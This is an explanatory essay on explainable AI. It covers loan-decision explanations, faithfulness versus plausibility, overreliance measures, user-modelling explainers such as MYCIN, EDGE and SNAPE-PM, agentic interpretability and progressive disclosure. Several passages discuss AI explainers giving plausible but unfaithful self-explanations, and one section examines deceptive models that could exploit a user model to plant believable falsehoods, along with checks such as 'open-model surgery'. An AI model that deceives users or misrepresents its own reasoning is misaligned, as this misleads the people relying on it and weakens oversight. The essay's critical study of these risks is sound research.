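# Explaining AI models in stages and in conversation, and the risk of trusting fluent explanations too much

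## What is being explained, to whom, and how success is measured

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to explain to people why an AI system produced a particular output. This was fairly easy with early rule-based programs, which could output the rule they had applied. One such program could justify a tax cut by stating that the preconditions for tax cuts are high inflation and a trade deficit, and that both were present. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) uses this example to show why explanation has since become difficult. A modern model may have millions of interacting variables, with no single rule to cite.

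Researchers have developed methods that explain each decision with one fixed object, such as a bar chart or a highlighted passage. Many people now use AI through chat, where they can ask follow-up questions and get answers that depend on what came before. This is called conversational explanation, and people disagree about whether it helps users understand more or only makes them feel that they do.

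### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's AI model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, owes £12,000, has missed two payments and has spent four years in the same job. The model whose behaviour needs explaining is the target model, and whatever produces the explanation is the explainer. The explainer may be an interface, a separate system or the target model itself.

Real credit models are rarely this simple, but let the target model be a sum, with income and debt in thousands of pounds:

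score = 2 × income + years in job − 2 × debt − 10 × missed payments

It approves anyone who scores 50 or more. The applicant scores 60 + 4 − 24 − 20 = 20.

The shortest useful explanation is the main reason, which here is low income. US lenders already have to supply something like it. Regulation B requires that the reasons they state "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials*, 2023).

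If the applicant wants more detail, the explainer can give the importance of each feature, a number that estimates how much that input contributed to the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes a family of methods that replace or delete one input at a time and record how much the output changes. Suppose a successful borrower with an income of £42,000, debts of £6,000, no missed payments and six years in the job scores 78. Compared with that borrower, the applicant loses 24 points for income, 20 for missed payments, 12 for debt and 2 for less time in the job, which accounts for the whole gap of 58.

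The scores add up neatly here because the model is a simple sum. In a neural network, inputs can matter jointly, and Sun points out that a list of separate scores cannot capture that. Even in the simple case, the explanation depends on which borrower the applicant is compared with. Compared with a borrower who earns £35,000, the applicant loses only 10 points for income, and the missed payments become the main reason. Both answers are true of the model, so the phrase "the main reason" should be treated with some caution.

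The explainer can also give a counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Wachter and colleagues define it as a statement that the model would have returned a different result if certain variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed the same. For the applicant, an income of £45,000 would have reversed the decision, since the extra £15,000 adds exactly the missing 30 points. A clean payment record together with a debt of £7,000 would also have reversed it.

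The formula cannot determine which of the two changes is smaller, because pounds of salary and missed payments have no common unit. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that the right counterfactual is the one the person concerned would find least burdensome. Someone on a fixed pay scale might find it far easier to pay off debt than to earn more. The explainer would have to find this out, and the answer can change once the person starts trying. An explainer's record or estimate of what the user knows, believes and wants is called a user model.

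A clear strength of counterfactuals is that they are always true of the target model, because they rest on its actual predictions instead of an approximation to it, as *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes. But they may not hold if the model changes. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that advice to a loan applicant guarantees the loan only if the lender is still using the same model when the applicant returns.

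### Understanding the decision, understanding the model

Suppose the applicant hears about the £45,000 and concludes that the lender has a minimum income. That conclusion is part of the applicant's mental model, the internal picture a person uses to predict what a system will do. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, add that people build mental models by using a system, and that prior knowledge and expectations shape these models.

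The applicant's picture of how the model decides is wrong. The model would approve someone on £23,000 with four years in the job, no debts and no missed payments, but reject someone like the applicant who earned £45,000 and had a third missed payment. The counterfactual was true and the applicant now understands the decision on their own loan, yet they would mispredict both of these cases. Researchers call how well a person, or another model, can predict the target model's output on new cases simulatability. An output that differs from what the user expected is an expectation violation, and this applicant is likely to encounter several.

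An applicant may have little need to know the model's internal logic. Wachter and colleagues argue that explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change, and that none of these aims requires an account of that logic. European law has moved in a similar direction. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered an Austrian mobile operator that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The CJEU held that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. In *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*, the law firm Arthur Cox reads the judgment as saying that disclosing the algorithm is not enough, but that it may be enough to say how different personal data would have changed the result, which is in effect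 a counterfactual explanation.

Other people need to understand the model, not just a single decision. An auditor who checks the lender for unfair treatment has to know how the model behaves across thousands of applicants. Anyone who uses a system every day also needs to know how it generally behaves, to predict what it will do next. Sanchez and colleagues describe a programmer who mistakenly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files on a project's "ignore" list, and may therefore send sensitive data to an outside company without knowing it. A correct explanation of any single output might not change that belief.

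### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what made the target model give its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued that researchers repeatedly confused the two and that this was dangerous. Its worst case is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not match how the model reached that prediction.

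The loan example shows how easily an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a lender's explainer was trained on refusal letters written by human staff. Its letter to a rejected applicant gives low income as the reason, as such letters usually do, when the target model's output actually depended on the applicant's postcode. The letter reads well but is false. A faithful letter might have sounded absurd if the model had relied on, say, the hour the form arrived.

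Jacovi and Goldberg argue against testing an explanation's faithfulness by asking people whether it is good or by checking whether it helps them make better decisions. People who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. To show the problem with the second test, they describe a fictional explainer that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon make better decisions because they trust the highlights that look better, even though none of the highlights reflect how the model works.

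The remaining option is to intervene on the model. Sun describes two standard checks on highlighted inputs: removing them should lower the model's confidence in its answer, and keeping only them should leave the answer unchanged. If blanking out the applicant's income barely changes the score, "low income" was not the reason. These checks also have weaknesses, because an application with the income left blank is unlike anything the model normally receives. There is also no observable record of the model's reasoning to compare the result with. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful and would rather ask how faithful it is for particular models and inputs.

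The problem is sharper when the target model is a language model that reads the application as text, because it can then give a self-explanation, its own account of why it gave an answer. It can also write a reasoning trace, the text it generates before its final answer. Sun distinguishes the two by timing. A model that answers first produces the answer *y* from the input *x*, then the explanation from *x* and *y*, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer. A model that writes a trace *r* first produces *y* from *x* and *r*, so the trace can affect the answer. Even then, a coherent trace may only justify an answer that the model reached in some other way.

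In *Explanations as Dialogues*, Mathur and Desai (2026) give the example of David, who is planning a weekend away and asks a travel assistant why it chose a destination. It replies that he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors, so it put family-friendly parks ahead of cities. That may be how it chose, but it may equally have assembled the reason afterwards from things David had said, and he can't tell which. Training may make the second more likely, since *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that tuning language models on human preferences can work against faithful self-explanation. This seems right as far as incentives go, because raters see the text and not the computation.

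### Trust, reliance and a misleading 81%

Trust is an attitude toward a system, and reliance is acting on its output. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) therefore concludes that questionnaires are suited to measuring trust, and observed behaviour to measuring reliance. A survey of experiments, *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), found mismatches between what participants reported and what they did in several studies. One reason is that people act on a system's output for motives other than trust, such as saving time or reducing their workload, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*.

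Overreliance means accepting an output when it is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) measures it as how often people agree with an AI when it is incorrect. For example, if a loan officer accepts or reverses each of 100 decisions by the target model, and 80 of those decisions are right, overreliance is the share of the 20 wrong decisions that the officer accepts.

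| | Officer accepts | Officer reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (80 cases) | 78 | 2 |
| Model wrong (20 cases) | 17 | 3 |

The officer ends up correct in 78 + 3 = 81 cases, one more than the model alone. But the officer accepted 17 of the model's 20 wrong decisions, so overreliance is 85%. This is hard to see from final accuracy because most of the model's decisions were right, and accepting all 100 without reading them would have made the officer correct in 80 cases.

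The figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Final accuracy is still the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026).

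Other measures reveal more. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists warning signs of excessive reliance, one of which is an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy. The officer shows this sign, accepting 95% of decisions from a model that is right 80% of the time. Another sign is accepting wrong suggestions more often than right ones. The officer doesn't show this one, accepting 85% of the wrong suggestions and 97.5% of the right ones.

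It also helps to know what the officer would have decided alone. Suppose the officer first judged all 100 cases unaided and got 66 right, including 58 where the model was right and 8 where it was wrong. After seeing the model's decisions, the officer corrected 20 of the 22 mistakes made where the model was right, but abandoned 5 of the 8 correct judgements made where it was wrong. Raees and Papangelis also record a formula for overreliance that counts only right answers abandoned because of the AI, divided by all initial disagreements with it. That gives 5 out of 30, or 17%. The same officer scores 85% or 17% depending on the definition, so comparing percentages from different experiments requires checking how each one defined overreliance.

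Calibration, the match between how reliable a person thinks a system is and how reliable it actually is, does not solve the officer's problem either. An officer may know that the model is right exactly 80% of the time, but be unable to tell its good decisions from its bad ones and do worse alone. That officer does best by accepting every decision, including all the wrong ones, so overreliance is 100%. An explanation can reduce overreliance only if it helps the officer judge the particular case.

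### Where the positions part

One view is that the explainer should model the user. Mathur and Desai describe Margaret, 72, who asks a health app what worried it and gets blood-pressure averages and an adherence score. The answer is accurate, but she reads it twice and never raises it with her doctor.

A related view is that explanations should come in stages, starting simple and adding detail on request. Designers call this progressive disclosure. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026) warn in *X-SYS* that complex displays can overload people and oversimplified ones can erode their trust. For the loan, a staged explanation could give the main reason first, then the weights, then the counterfactual.

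Critics answer that people place undeserved trust in fluent explanations, which read easily and sound coherent whether or not they are true. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites evidence that people given long written explanations tend to believe the plausible-sounding ones without checking them closely. A smooth conversation might also contribute to the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works better than they do.

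These positions are partly compatible, since Margaret needs a better answer whether or not David is being misled. They differ on factual questions, such as whether people predict the target model better after talking with an explainer than after reading a fixed explanation, and whether explanations help people reject wrong outputs or make them more likely to accept both right and wrong ones. It also matters whether a language model can report what actually produced its answer, and whether fitting an explanation to what the user expects makes it less true.

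## The case for an explainer that models the user

Margaret's health app gave her an accurate answer that she could not use. People who think explainers should model their users count that as a failed explanation, because they believe the purpose of an explanation is to help a particular person understand.

If that is right, no single text can be best for everyone. A beginner needs definitions that would waste an expert's time, and may not understand a comparison that makes things clear to the expert. So the explainer needs to estimate what the user already knows. Its first estimate will usually be poor because it has little information about the user, so it also needs a way to notice when an explanation has failed and try another.

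A program can't know a stranger's mind, but neither can a human teacher, who can still adjust an explanation when the student is confused. Moore and Paris (1992), in *Exploiting user feedback to compensate for the unreliability of user models*, argue that a program could do the same. In their example, a student asks how to store the operators in a calculator program. The teacher suggests giving each operator a code number, and the student confuses these codes with the numbers that determine which operation comes first. When the student later manages only "Oh... uh... uh...", the teacher offers a different method. With a complete picture of the student, the teacher would have given the fuller explanation at the start, but reached it instead by reacting to the student's confusion.

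### MYCIN recites its rules

Early explainers did not model the user. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, stored its medical knowledge as if-then rules. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how a doctor could interrupt the program by typing WHY or HOW.

In one transcript, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, lists three facts already established about the organism, and prints the rule it is trying to apply. Under that rule, if the three facts hold and the infection began outside hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN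 gives the next rule up, which uses the category to help identify the organism. HOW works in the other direction, by tracing how MYCIN established a fact. When the doctor asks this about one of the three facts, a laboratory stain result, MYCIN answers "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

Two simple mechanisms made this possible. During the consultation, MYCIN built a tree of its goals and recorded which rules it had tried for each goal and whether they had succeeded. It moved up the tree to answer WHY and down the tree to answer HOW. To produce English, it used templates. All its rules were built from about 60 basic functions, and each function had a translation with blanks to fill in.

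These explanations were faithful almost by construction, since the text came from the same rules that produced the advice. Language models' explanations of themselves have no such guarantee. But every doctor who typed WHY at the same point got the same words. A doctor who did not see why hospital infections should differ from others could only type WHY again and read another rule. Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, attributes this partly to the programs having no record of how they had put an explanation together, which left them unable to offer a clearer one. They also could not justify the rules themselves, because the people who wrote the rules had not included their reasoning.

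### A stored plan and a user who says "Huh?"

Moore and Swartout (1989), in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, set out to supply the missing record. Their system planned each explanation from a set of strategies and stored its goal, the plan it chose and any assumptions it made about the user. Moore and Paris show the same approach in the Program Enhancement Advisor, which suggested improvements to Lisp programs.

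The advisor builds its user model before the conversation starts. It assumes every user knows some basic concepts, then scans the user's code for evidence of others. Someone who has written (SETQ X 1), a command that stores the value 1 under the name X, presumably understands assignment and simple variables, so the advisor adds those concepts to the model. The user then says they want to make the program easier to read and maintain, and the advisor adds both goals.

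The advisor recommends replacing SETQ with a related command, SETF, and the user asks why. The advisor finds six goals that the change would serve, ranging from very technical ones to "enhance the program". It chooses maintainability, the most specific goal that the user is known to share. It answers that SETF can assign a value to any "generalized variable", whereas SETQ works only on simple variables.

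The user model has no entry for "generalized variable", so in verbose mode the advisor would have added a definition. In terse mode, it uses the term without defining it and notes at that point in the stored plan that it assumed the user knows the term.

The user types "Huh?", which gives no hint of what went wrong. The advisor searches the stored plan, finds the note, and makes defining the term its new goal. It can do this in three ways: name the broader class, give examples, or generalise from something familiar. Other things being equal, it chooses the definition that uses the most concepts the user already has. Generalising from simple variables uses four such concepts and the other methods use two each, so the advisor generalises. The user types "Huh?" again. A rule for repeated failures favours examples, so the advisor gives two that fit what it found in the user's code.

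The user model could also have wrongly listed "generalized variable" as known. The plan would then have contained no note for the advisor to find, so the advisor would have tried to replan the whole explanation. If it had no other strategy left, it would have shown a menu of questions that included "What is a generalized variable?" This fallback is slower, but the user still gets an answer. It is probably the best argument for the design, because it makes a poor user model tolerable.

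Tailoring did not make the explanations less faithful either. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) lists fidelity first among its criteria for a good explainer. It rules out text that a programmer wrote in advance, since the program may later change while the text stays the same. The explainer has to build its sentences from the same knowledge that the program uses to solve problems. The user model then affects which true statements the user sees, and in what order. This protection requires a knowledge base to read from, which a neural network does not offer.

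The design has two gaps that matter for explaining AI models. Its user model is an overlay, which represents the user's knowledge as a subset of the program's own. An overlay can record that a user lacks a concept, but not that the user believes something false. It could not represent the mistake of the loan applicant who wrongly concluded that the lender required a minimum income. Moore and Paris state that their system does not try to detect or correct such errors.

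The other gap is in how the system handles silence. Moore and Paris suggest that the advisor could mark a concept as known if the user asks nothing further after it defines the concept. But users who wrongly think they understand also ask nothing further. A system that repairs its explanations only when someone complains will miss these users, who are the ones critics of fluent explanations worry about.

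### EDGE asks the questions

Alison Cawsey's EDGE, built at about the same time, partly closed the second gap. It taught people how simple electrical circuits work, which takes too long to explain in one piece. Cawsey (1991), in *Generating Interactive Explanations*, notes that human experts giving long explanations check the novice's understanding as they go. EDGE therefore planned a little, produced a sentence and paused for a response.

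EDGE kept updating its model of the user. According to Carberry's review of Cawsey's book *Explanation and Interaction*, the system first assumed that the user knew what people at their stated level of expertise typically know. Each response could then change the entry for a particular concept. It could also change the estimated level of expertise, which altered the assumptions about many other concepts at once.

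Cawsey and Raudaskoski give an exchange about a light-detector circuit in *Repair Work in Human-Computer Dialogue*. When the user types "Huh?", EDGE, like the Lisp advisor, looks for an assumption that might have been mistaken. It checks its guess by asking whether the user knows what sort of circuit this is. When the user says no, EDGE explains that it is a kind of potential-divider circuit, then says "Anyway" and returns to its earlier explanation.

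In another of their exchanges, the user has not complained. EDGE asks what the circuit's output voltage is, and the user answers "High". EDGE rejects the answer, explains that the circuit is like a heat detector except that its output depends on light, and asks the question again. The user may well have thought everything was clear until then. A question with a right answer can reveal a misunderstanding that the user doesn't know about, which an explainer would miss if it only waited for the user to say "Huh?"

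The Lisp advisor did not ask such questions because Moore and Paris think it inappropriate for an advice system to test its users or to elaborate without being asked. EDGE is a tutor with a curriculum to get through, they argue, while people consult an expert system for advice. They have a point, because few people want to take a test after being refused a loan, even if two or three questions about imaginary borrowers would quickly expose the loan applicant's belief in a minimum income. Quizzing seems easier to justify for someone who will use a system every day or has to audit it.

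None of this shows that users understood more. Cawsey had people use EDGE to learn about four circuits and then fill in a questionnaire, but Carberry notes that the main purpose was to find improvements, not to test the underlying approach. The users also interacted with EDGE through menus, so they could ask only what the designer had foreseen.

### Explanation as joint work

*Explanation as a Social Practice*, published by Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues in 2021, provides a general theory for this line of thought. It treats an explanation as something that two people, the explainer and the recipient, construct together. This co-construction has two parts. Monitoring means watching for signs of what the recipient has and has not followed. Scaffolding means adjusting the help in response, with more support where the recipient struggles and less as they begin to manage alone. EDGE was monitoring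 when it asked about the output voltage and scaffolding when it compared the circuit with a heat detector.

The theory also gives users a larger role than a user model alone would suggest, because they can change what the explanation is about as well as supply evidence about what they know. An applicant might begin by asking why the lender refused the loan, and finish by asking whether to pay off a debt now or wait until a missed payment drops off the record. An explainer that kept to the original question could tailor its answer well to the applicant and still not address what they now want to know.

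An explainer can fail at judging what the user understands or at adapting to it. It might notice confusion but only repeat itself, or adapt skilfully to a user it has misjudged. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models do either well.

### SNAPE-PM, step by step

*SNAPE-PM* (Robrecht, Kowalski and Kopp, 2025) turns the idea of co-construction into a working program with explicit mathematics. The program explains the board game Quarto, in which players choose each other's pieces. It stores the game's rules and strategy as a network of small facts and keeps an estimate of how well the user has understood each one.

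It also estimates four traits of the user:

- expertise, meaning what the user knew about board games beforehand
- cognitive load, or how much of the user's working memory the explanation is taking up
- attentiveness, which affects how likely the user is to miss a statement altogether
- cooperativeness, the user's willingness to speak up when something is unclear

The user can click a happy or an unhappy face, type a question, or do nothing. Each response shifts the estimates. Positive feedback raises estimated expertise because an earlier study by the group found that people who rated themselves as more expert gave more positive feedback. Frequent feedback of any kind suggests attentiveness, and typed questions suggest cooperativeness. Typing more slowly and deleting more than is usual for that user suggests a high load.

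The program does the updating with a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that it revises at every step. Each trait can be low, medium or high, and the rule for revising it is roughly

new belief in a level ∝ chance of this feedback at that level × previous belief in that level

with an allowance for the trait having changed since the last step. Suppose the program starts with a belief of one third in each level of expertise, and that the chance of a happy face is 0.2 for low expertise, 0.4 for medium and 0.6 for high. (These figures are invented.) After one happy face the beliefs become 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. A second happy face would move them further in the same direction, and a run of steps with no happy face would bring them back.

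The program chooses what to say next in a separate calculation. It treats the choice as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices by specifying the possible situations, the actions available, the chance that each action works and the reward for taking it. The situation, or state, consists of the four traits, any question waiting for an answer, the facts under discussion, the program's estimate of how well the user understands each fact, and the progress through the current block of related facts.

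The program can provide a new fact, deepen one it has already introduced, or answer a question. It also chooses how to do each. It can state a new fact plainly or through a comparison with another game, for example by saying that in Quarto, unlike in chess, your opponent decides which piece you play. It can deepen a fact by repeating it, giving an example, drawing a comparison or adding information.

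Estimated expertise largely settles whether a new fact arrives as a statement or a comparison. The program predicts the user's understanding, on a scale from 0 to 1, as follows:

after a plain statement = 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × expertise ÷ complexity)

after a comparison = 0.5 × (1 + expertise² ÷ complexity)

For a fact of complexity 1 and a user whose expertise is 0.4, the statement gives 0.60 and the comparison 0.58. At an expertise of 0.8, the statement gives 0.70 and the comparison 0.82. The two lines cross at 0.5, so the program should use plain statements below that point and comparisons above it. The user's load determines how much the program says at once. Capacity is 5 × (1 − load), so a user with a load of 0.6 gets two simple facts at a time, or one that is twice as complex.

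When the program deepens a fact with an example or a comparison, the chance that the message gets through equals the user's attentiveness. For a repetition or an additional detail, the chance is halfway between attentiveness and 1. If attentiveness is 0.6, the chances are 60% and 80% respectively.

The rewards are penalties, and the program looks for the way to finish with the smallest total penalty. The reward for providing a new fact is the user's average understanding of its prerequisites, minus 1. If the user has understood two prerequisites at 0.9 and 0.7, the reward is −0.2, and if the user has grasped neither, it is −1. Going back to deepen an earlier fact carries a penalty of at least 1, and more if the fact is far from what the program said last, which discourages jumping around. Answering a question carries a heavy penalty unless the user asked it, in which case there is none. The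 program cannot leave a block until it estimates that the user has grasped all of it, unless the user asks to move on, so it has to go back over weak points despite the penalty.

To pick a move, the program simulates many possible continuations and compares their total rewards. It then makes the move and waits for feedback. The feedback changes the traits, which changes the predicted effects of every move, and the program builds a new decision problem from the updated predictions.

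Robrecht and colleagues tested all this on simulated users. Each of the first four gave feedback at random, with fixed probabilities, in 140 conversations.

| Simulated user | Steps with no feedback | Share of feedback that was positive | Average length of explanation, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermione | 10% | 90% | 135 |
| Ron | 60% | 80% | 173 |
| Harry | 40% | 30% | 375 |
| Neville | 20% | 30% | 482 |

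The program behaved differently with each of them. It mostly gave Hermione and Ron new facts, and mostly went back over old ones with Harry and Neville. A fifth simulated user, Luna, changed her behaviour every 30 steps. The estimate of her expertise fell quickly when she began to struggle while still giving plenty of feedback, but rose only slowly when she improved while staying silent 70% of the time.

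These results show that the system responds to feedback, but not that it helps anyone understand, because no people took part. The simulated users couldn't learn anything. Fixed probabilities generated their feedback, so Neville would have responded the same way to a good explanation as to a bad one. A person in Neville's place would surely have given up long before step 482. Robrecht and colleagues themselves call the reliance on simulated users a severe limitation.

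One result also fits poorly with the design. The program used comparisons more often than plain statements for all four users, including Harry and Neville, whose estimated expertise averaged about 0.47. The formulas favour plain statements below 0.5, and Robrecht and colleagues warn that comparisons with unfamiliar games are likely to confuse beginners. Fluctuations in the estimates may explain the result, but adaptation was meant to protect these two users from such confusion.

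Real people would probably also give the program much less information. Hermione and Neville responded with questions or other substantive comments in 40% of steps. In the studies that Robrecht and colleagues cite, people did so at rates from 0 to 60% when talking to another person, but only 0 to 10% when talking to an artificial agent. Luna's silent spell suggests that the user model becomes outdated when users stop responding. Using positive feedback as the sign of expertise is also risky, because someone who clicks the happy face out of politeness will look like an expert and get explanations meant for one.

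Robrecht and colleagues say that an earlier, simpler version of the system improved its users' understanding. That is evidence for adaptive explanation in general, but it doesn't show that tracking four traits adds anything. Knowing the rules of a board game is also very different from being able to predict an AI model.

### Asking the model to teach people about itself

EDGE explained circuits, and SNAPE-PM explains a game. The Lisp advisor explained its own recommendations, but it could take the reasons from a knowledge base that people had written. A large language model has no such knowledge base, but it can hold a conversation on almost any subject, which none of these systems could.

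In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose using that ability. Interpretability is the study of how AI models work. Most of it is what they call inspective interpretability, in which people examine a model from outside, for example by measuring activity in parts of a network. In agentic interpretability, the language model being studied is also the explainer, and it actively helps a person understand it over several turns of conversation. It builds a model of the user and uses this to improve the user's mental model of the language model.

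The proposal has three components. The first is proactive assistance, in which the model may offer a clarification that nobody requested or suggest something worth exploring. The second is interaction over many turns, so that an explanation can start rough and improve. The third is what Kim and colleagues call a mutual mental model. The language model tracks what the user knows and has misunderstood, while the user builds an understanding of the language model.

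Their definition doesn't specify what form the user model takes. It can be implicit, as when a chatbot's later answers reflect an earlier remark that the user knows nothing about gravitational waves, or explicit, such as an organised record of what the user has said they do and don't understand. Modern language models provide the implicit kind with almost no extra work, but people can read and correct an explicit user model, as they could with SNAPE-PM's estimates.

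Kim and colleagues expect that an explainer that tries hard to help at every turn but has no model of the user would do well with simple ideas. With complex ones, it would succeed only by luck or by saying everything that any user might need. The user would have to keep reminding it of the same things, for example by repeating in each message that they are not familiar with string theory and only want enough for casual conversation.

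Their main example is chess. Earlier work had taken concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that plays far better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero built on a language model, which could do the teaching itself. It would learn through conversation that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It would then introduce a concept that humans have no name for, labelled *super_chess_37*, through puzzles designed for that player, and explain it a little at a time while the player asks questions.

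The example draws on psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of a zone of proximal development, the range of tasks that a learner can't yet do alone but can do with guidance. Puzzles are useful for teaching only within that zone, since easier ones teach nothing new and harder ones are baffling. Two players of equal strength may have different zones, so the teacher has to find each player's. This is another case of scaffolding, and the argument for a user model is especially persuasive here because nobody could write a standard textbook chapter on an idea that no human has yet grasped.

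This hypothetical example is a favourable one because a chess lesson can be checked independently, by testing whether the player gets better at recognising the concept in new positions. Answers to many questions about AI models are harder to check. The refused applicant who asks a language model why it turned them down has no new cases on which to test the explanation.

A second hypothetical example is closer to the everyday work of AI companies. Kim and colleagues imagine a model trained on the whole history of a development project, including its code changes, failed experiments and staff discussions. If a researcher asked it about a fault, its suggestions would take account of what that researcher already knew and had overlooked. They see this partly as a way to stop people falling further behind as models improve. For that reason, they value people's understanding of a model for its own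 sake, apart from any task it helps with.

### When the explainer does not cooperate

The approach depends on the model being cooperative. Kim and colleagues concede that it may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and that inspective methods may be better suited to high-stakes work such as auditing a model for hidden goals. They also accept that conversation is an inefficient way to get a complete account of anything. In 2025 they judged that the most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and argued that people should learn what they could while that remained true.

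This concession is large because it excludes the cases in which a wrong mental model would do the most harm, and users can't easily tell from the conversation whether theirs is one of them. The user model makes these cases worse, because an explainer with a good record of what someone believes also has what it needs to choose a falsehood that the person will accept. Kim and colleagues note that even without deception, a model's picture of its user may affect its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways.

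They do suggest "open-model surgery" as one way to make conversation useful with a model that might be deceptive. Researchers would talk to the model while interfering with its internal workings, for instance by disabling some connections or amplifying some activity, and ask it to explain what had changed. Surgeons do something similar when they keep a patient awake and talking during a brain operation. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with evidence the researchers could see for themselves.

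The suggestion is useful because it brings in evidence that does not depend on the model's word. But a contradiction would be hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues grant elsewhere that models often do not know why they behave as they do, so a false account of an intervention could come from ignorance as easily as from deceit. An account that matched the intervention would support only the model's explanation of that one change.

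### A conversation leaves no shared record

A more practical objection, which applies even when the model is entirely honest, is that explaining through conversation gives each person a different explanation, so they have no shared one to agree on. Inspective methods usually produce something everyone can look at, such as an image with the important pixels highlighted or a list of influential training examples. People can then criticise it and come to an agreement about it.

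Kim and colleagues answer that the model can write a summary at the end, like meeting notes. Users could check their understanding against it, and people could work with the model to improve it over several drafts. They admit that good summaries are not easy to write, but point out that language models have become much better at writing them.

A summary deals with part of the problem, because it gives people something to share and might expose a misunderstanding that the conversation had hidden. But the same explainer writes it, so if the explanation was wrong, an accurate summary will repeat the error. It also records one user's conversation with the model, and the next user may have heard something different.

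Moore and Swartout's system stored a plan for each explanation before the user saw any of it. The plan recorded the purpose of each part and what the system had assumed about the user, so somebody investigating a bad explanation could have read it and found the faulty assumption. A language model's user model is usually implicit, so there is no equivalent to read, although designers could require the model to keep an explicit one alongside the transcript.

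Even that would not be enough for the lender's auditor. Summaries from a hundred refused applicants would show what the explainer had told each of them, and might show that it had given two applicants with identical finances different main reasons. Both reasons could be true if the explainer had compared the two applicants with different borrowers. To find out whether they were, the auditor would have to test the target model directly.

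## The case for showing detail in stages

An explainer that models its user can misjudge them, and it can give two people explanations that are hard to compare. A more modest proposal is to let users choose how much detail they see. The explainer shows everyone the same simple account first, with a button for more detail. It doesn't need to work out who is an expert, because an expert can press the button. Two people with the same case get the same layers of detail, so an auditor can also read every layer in advance.

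### Training wheels for a word processor

Progressive disclosure began in interface design as a way to handle too many controls. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, trace it to the Xerox Star, an early office computer with a graphical interface, and to the first word processors.

In an article also called *Progressive Disclosure* (2026), the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen bases his case for showing detail in stages mainly on a 1984 study by John Carroll and Caroline Carrithers at IBM. They blocked the advanced functions of a commercial word processor for beginners, who saw a "not available" message if they chose one. These beginners learned to type a letter faster than people who had the full program, and scored better on a comprehension test afterwards. The people with the full program spent almost a quarter of their time recovering from errors that the blocked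 version made impossible.

This evidence only partly applies to explanations. A beginner can type a correct letter without ever finding an advanced command, but someone who never finds the second half of an explanation may make a mistake that it would have prevented.

Another of Nielsen's arguments applies better here. He distinguishes progressive disclosure from adaptive menus, which reorder commands according to recent use, so that commands move from where people last found them. Fixed layers let people learn where to look. A loan applicant who returns after a second refusal would know where to find the points for each factor, but might not if the explainer had since revised its model of the user.

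### A mood meter that shows its working

Springer and Whittaker turned to progressive disclosure after trying to show users everything at once. They built the E-meter, a web page where people write about an emotional experience while a gauge shows an estimate of how positive or negative the writing is. The target model is a linear regression that adds up a weight for each word it recognises, much as the loan model adds up points. The researchers trained it on 6,249 short diary entries by 164 people who had also rated their own moods, and kept the 600 words that best predicted those ratings.

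The model is not very accurate. Its average error was 0.95 on a mood scale from −3 to 3, which equals 15.83 points on the gauge's scale from 0 to 100. It also ignores context. When one user wrote "I was not thrilled", the meter treated "thrilled" as very positive, as Springer and Whittaker (2018) report in a companion paper, *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*.

The E-meter has two versions that use the same model. In the document-level version, users see only the gauge, which turns greener as the text becomes more positive and redder as it becomes more negative. The word-level version also highlights each word the model recognises, in green if positive and in orange or red if negative. Because the model is a simple sum, the highlighting is close to a complete and faithful explanation, so any trouble users have with it must come from something other than unfaithfulness.

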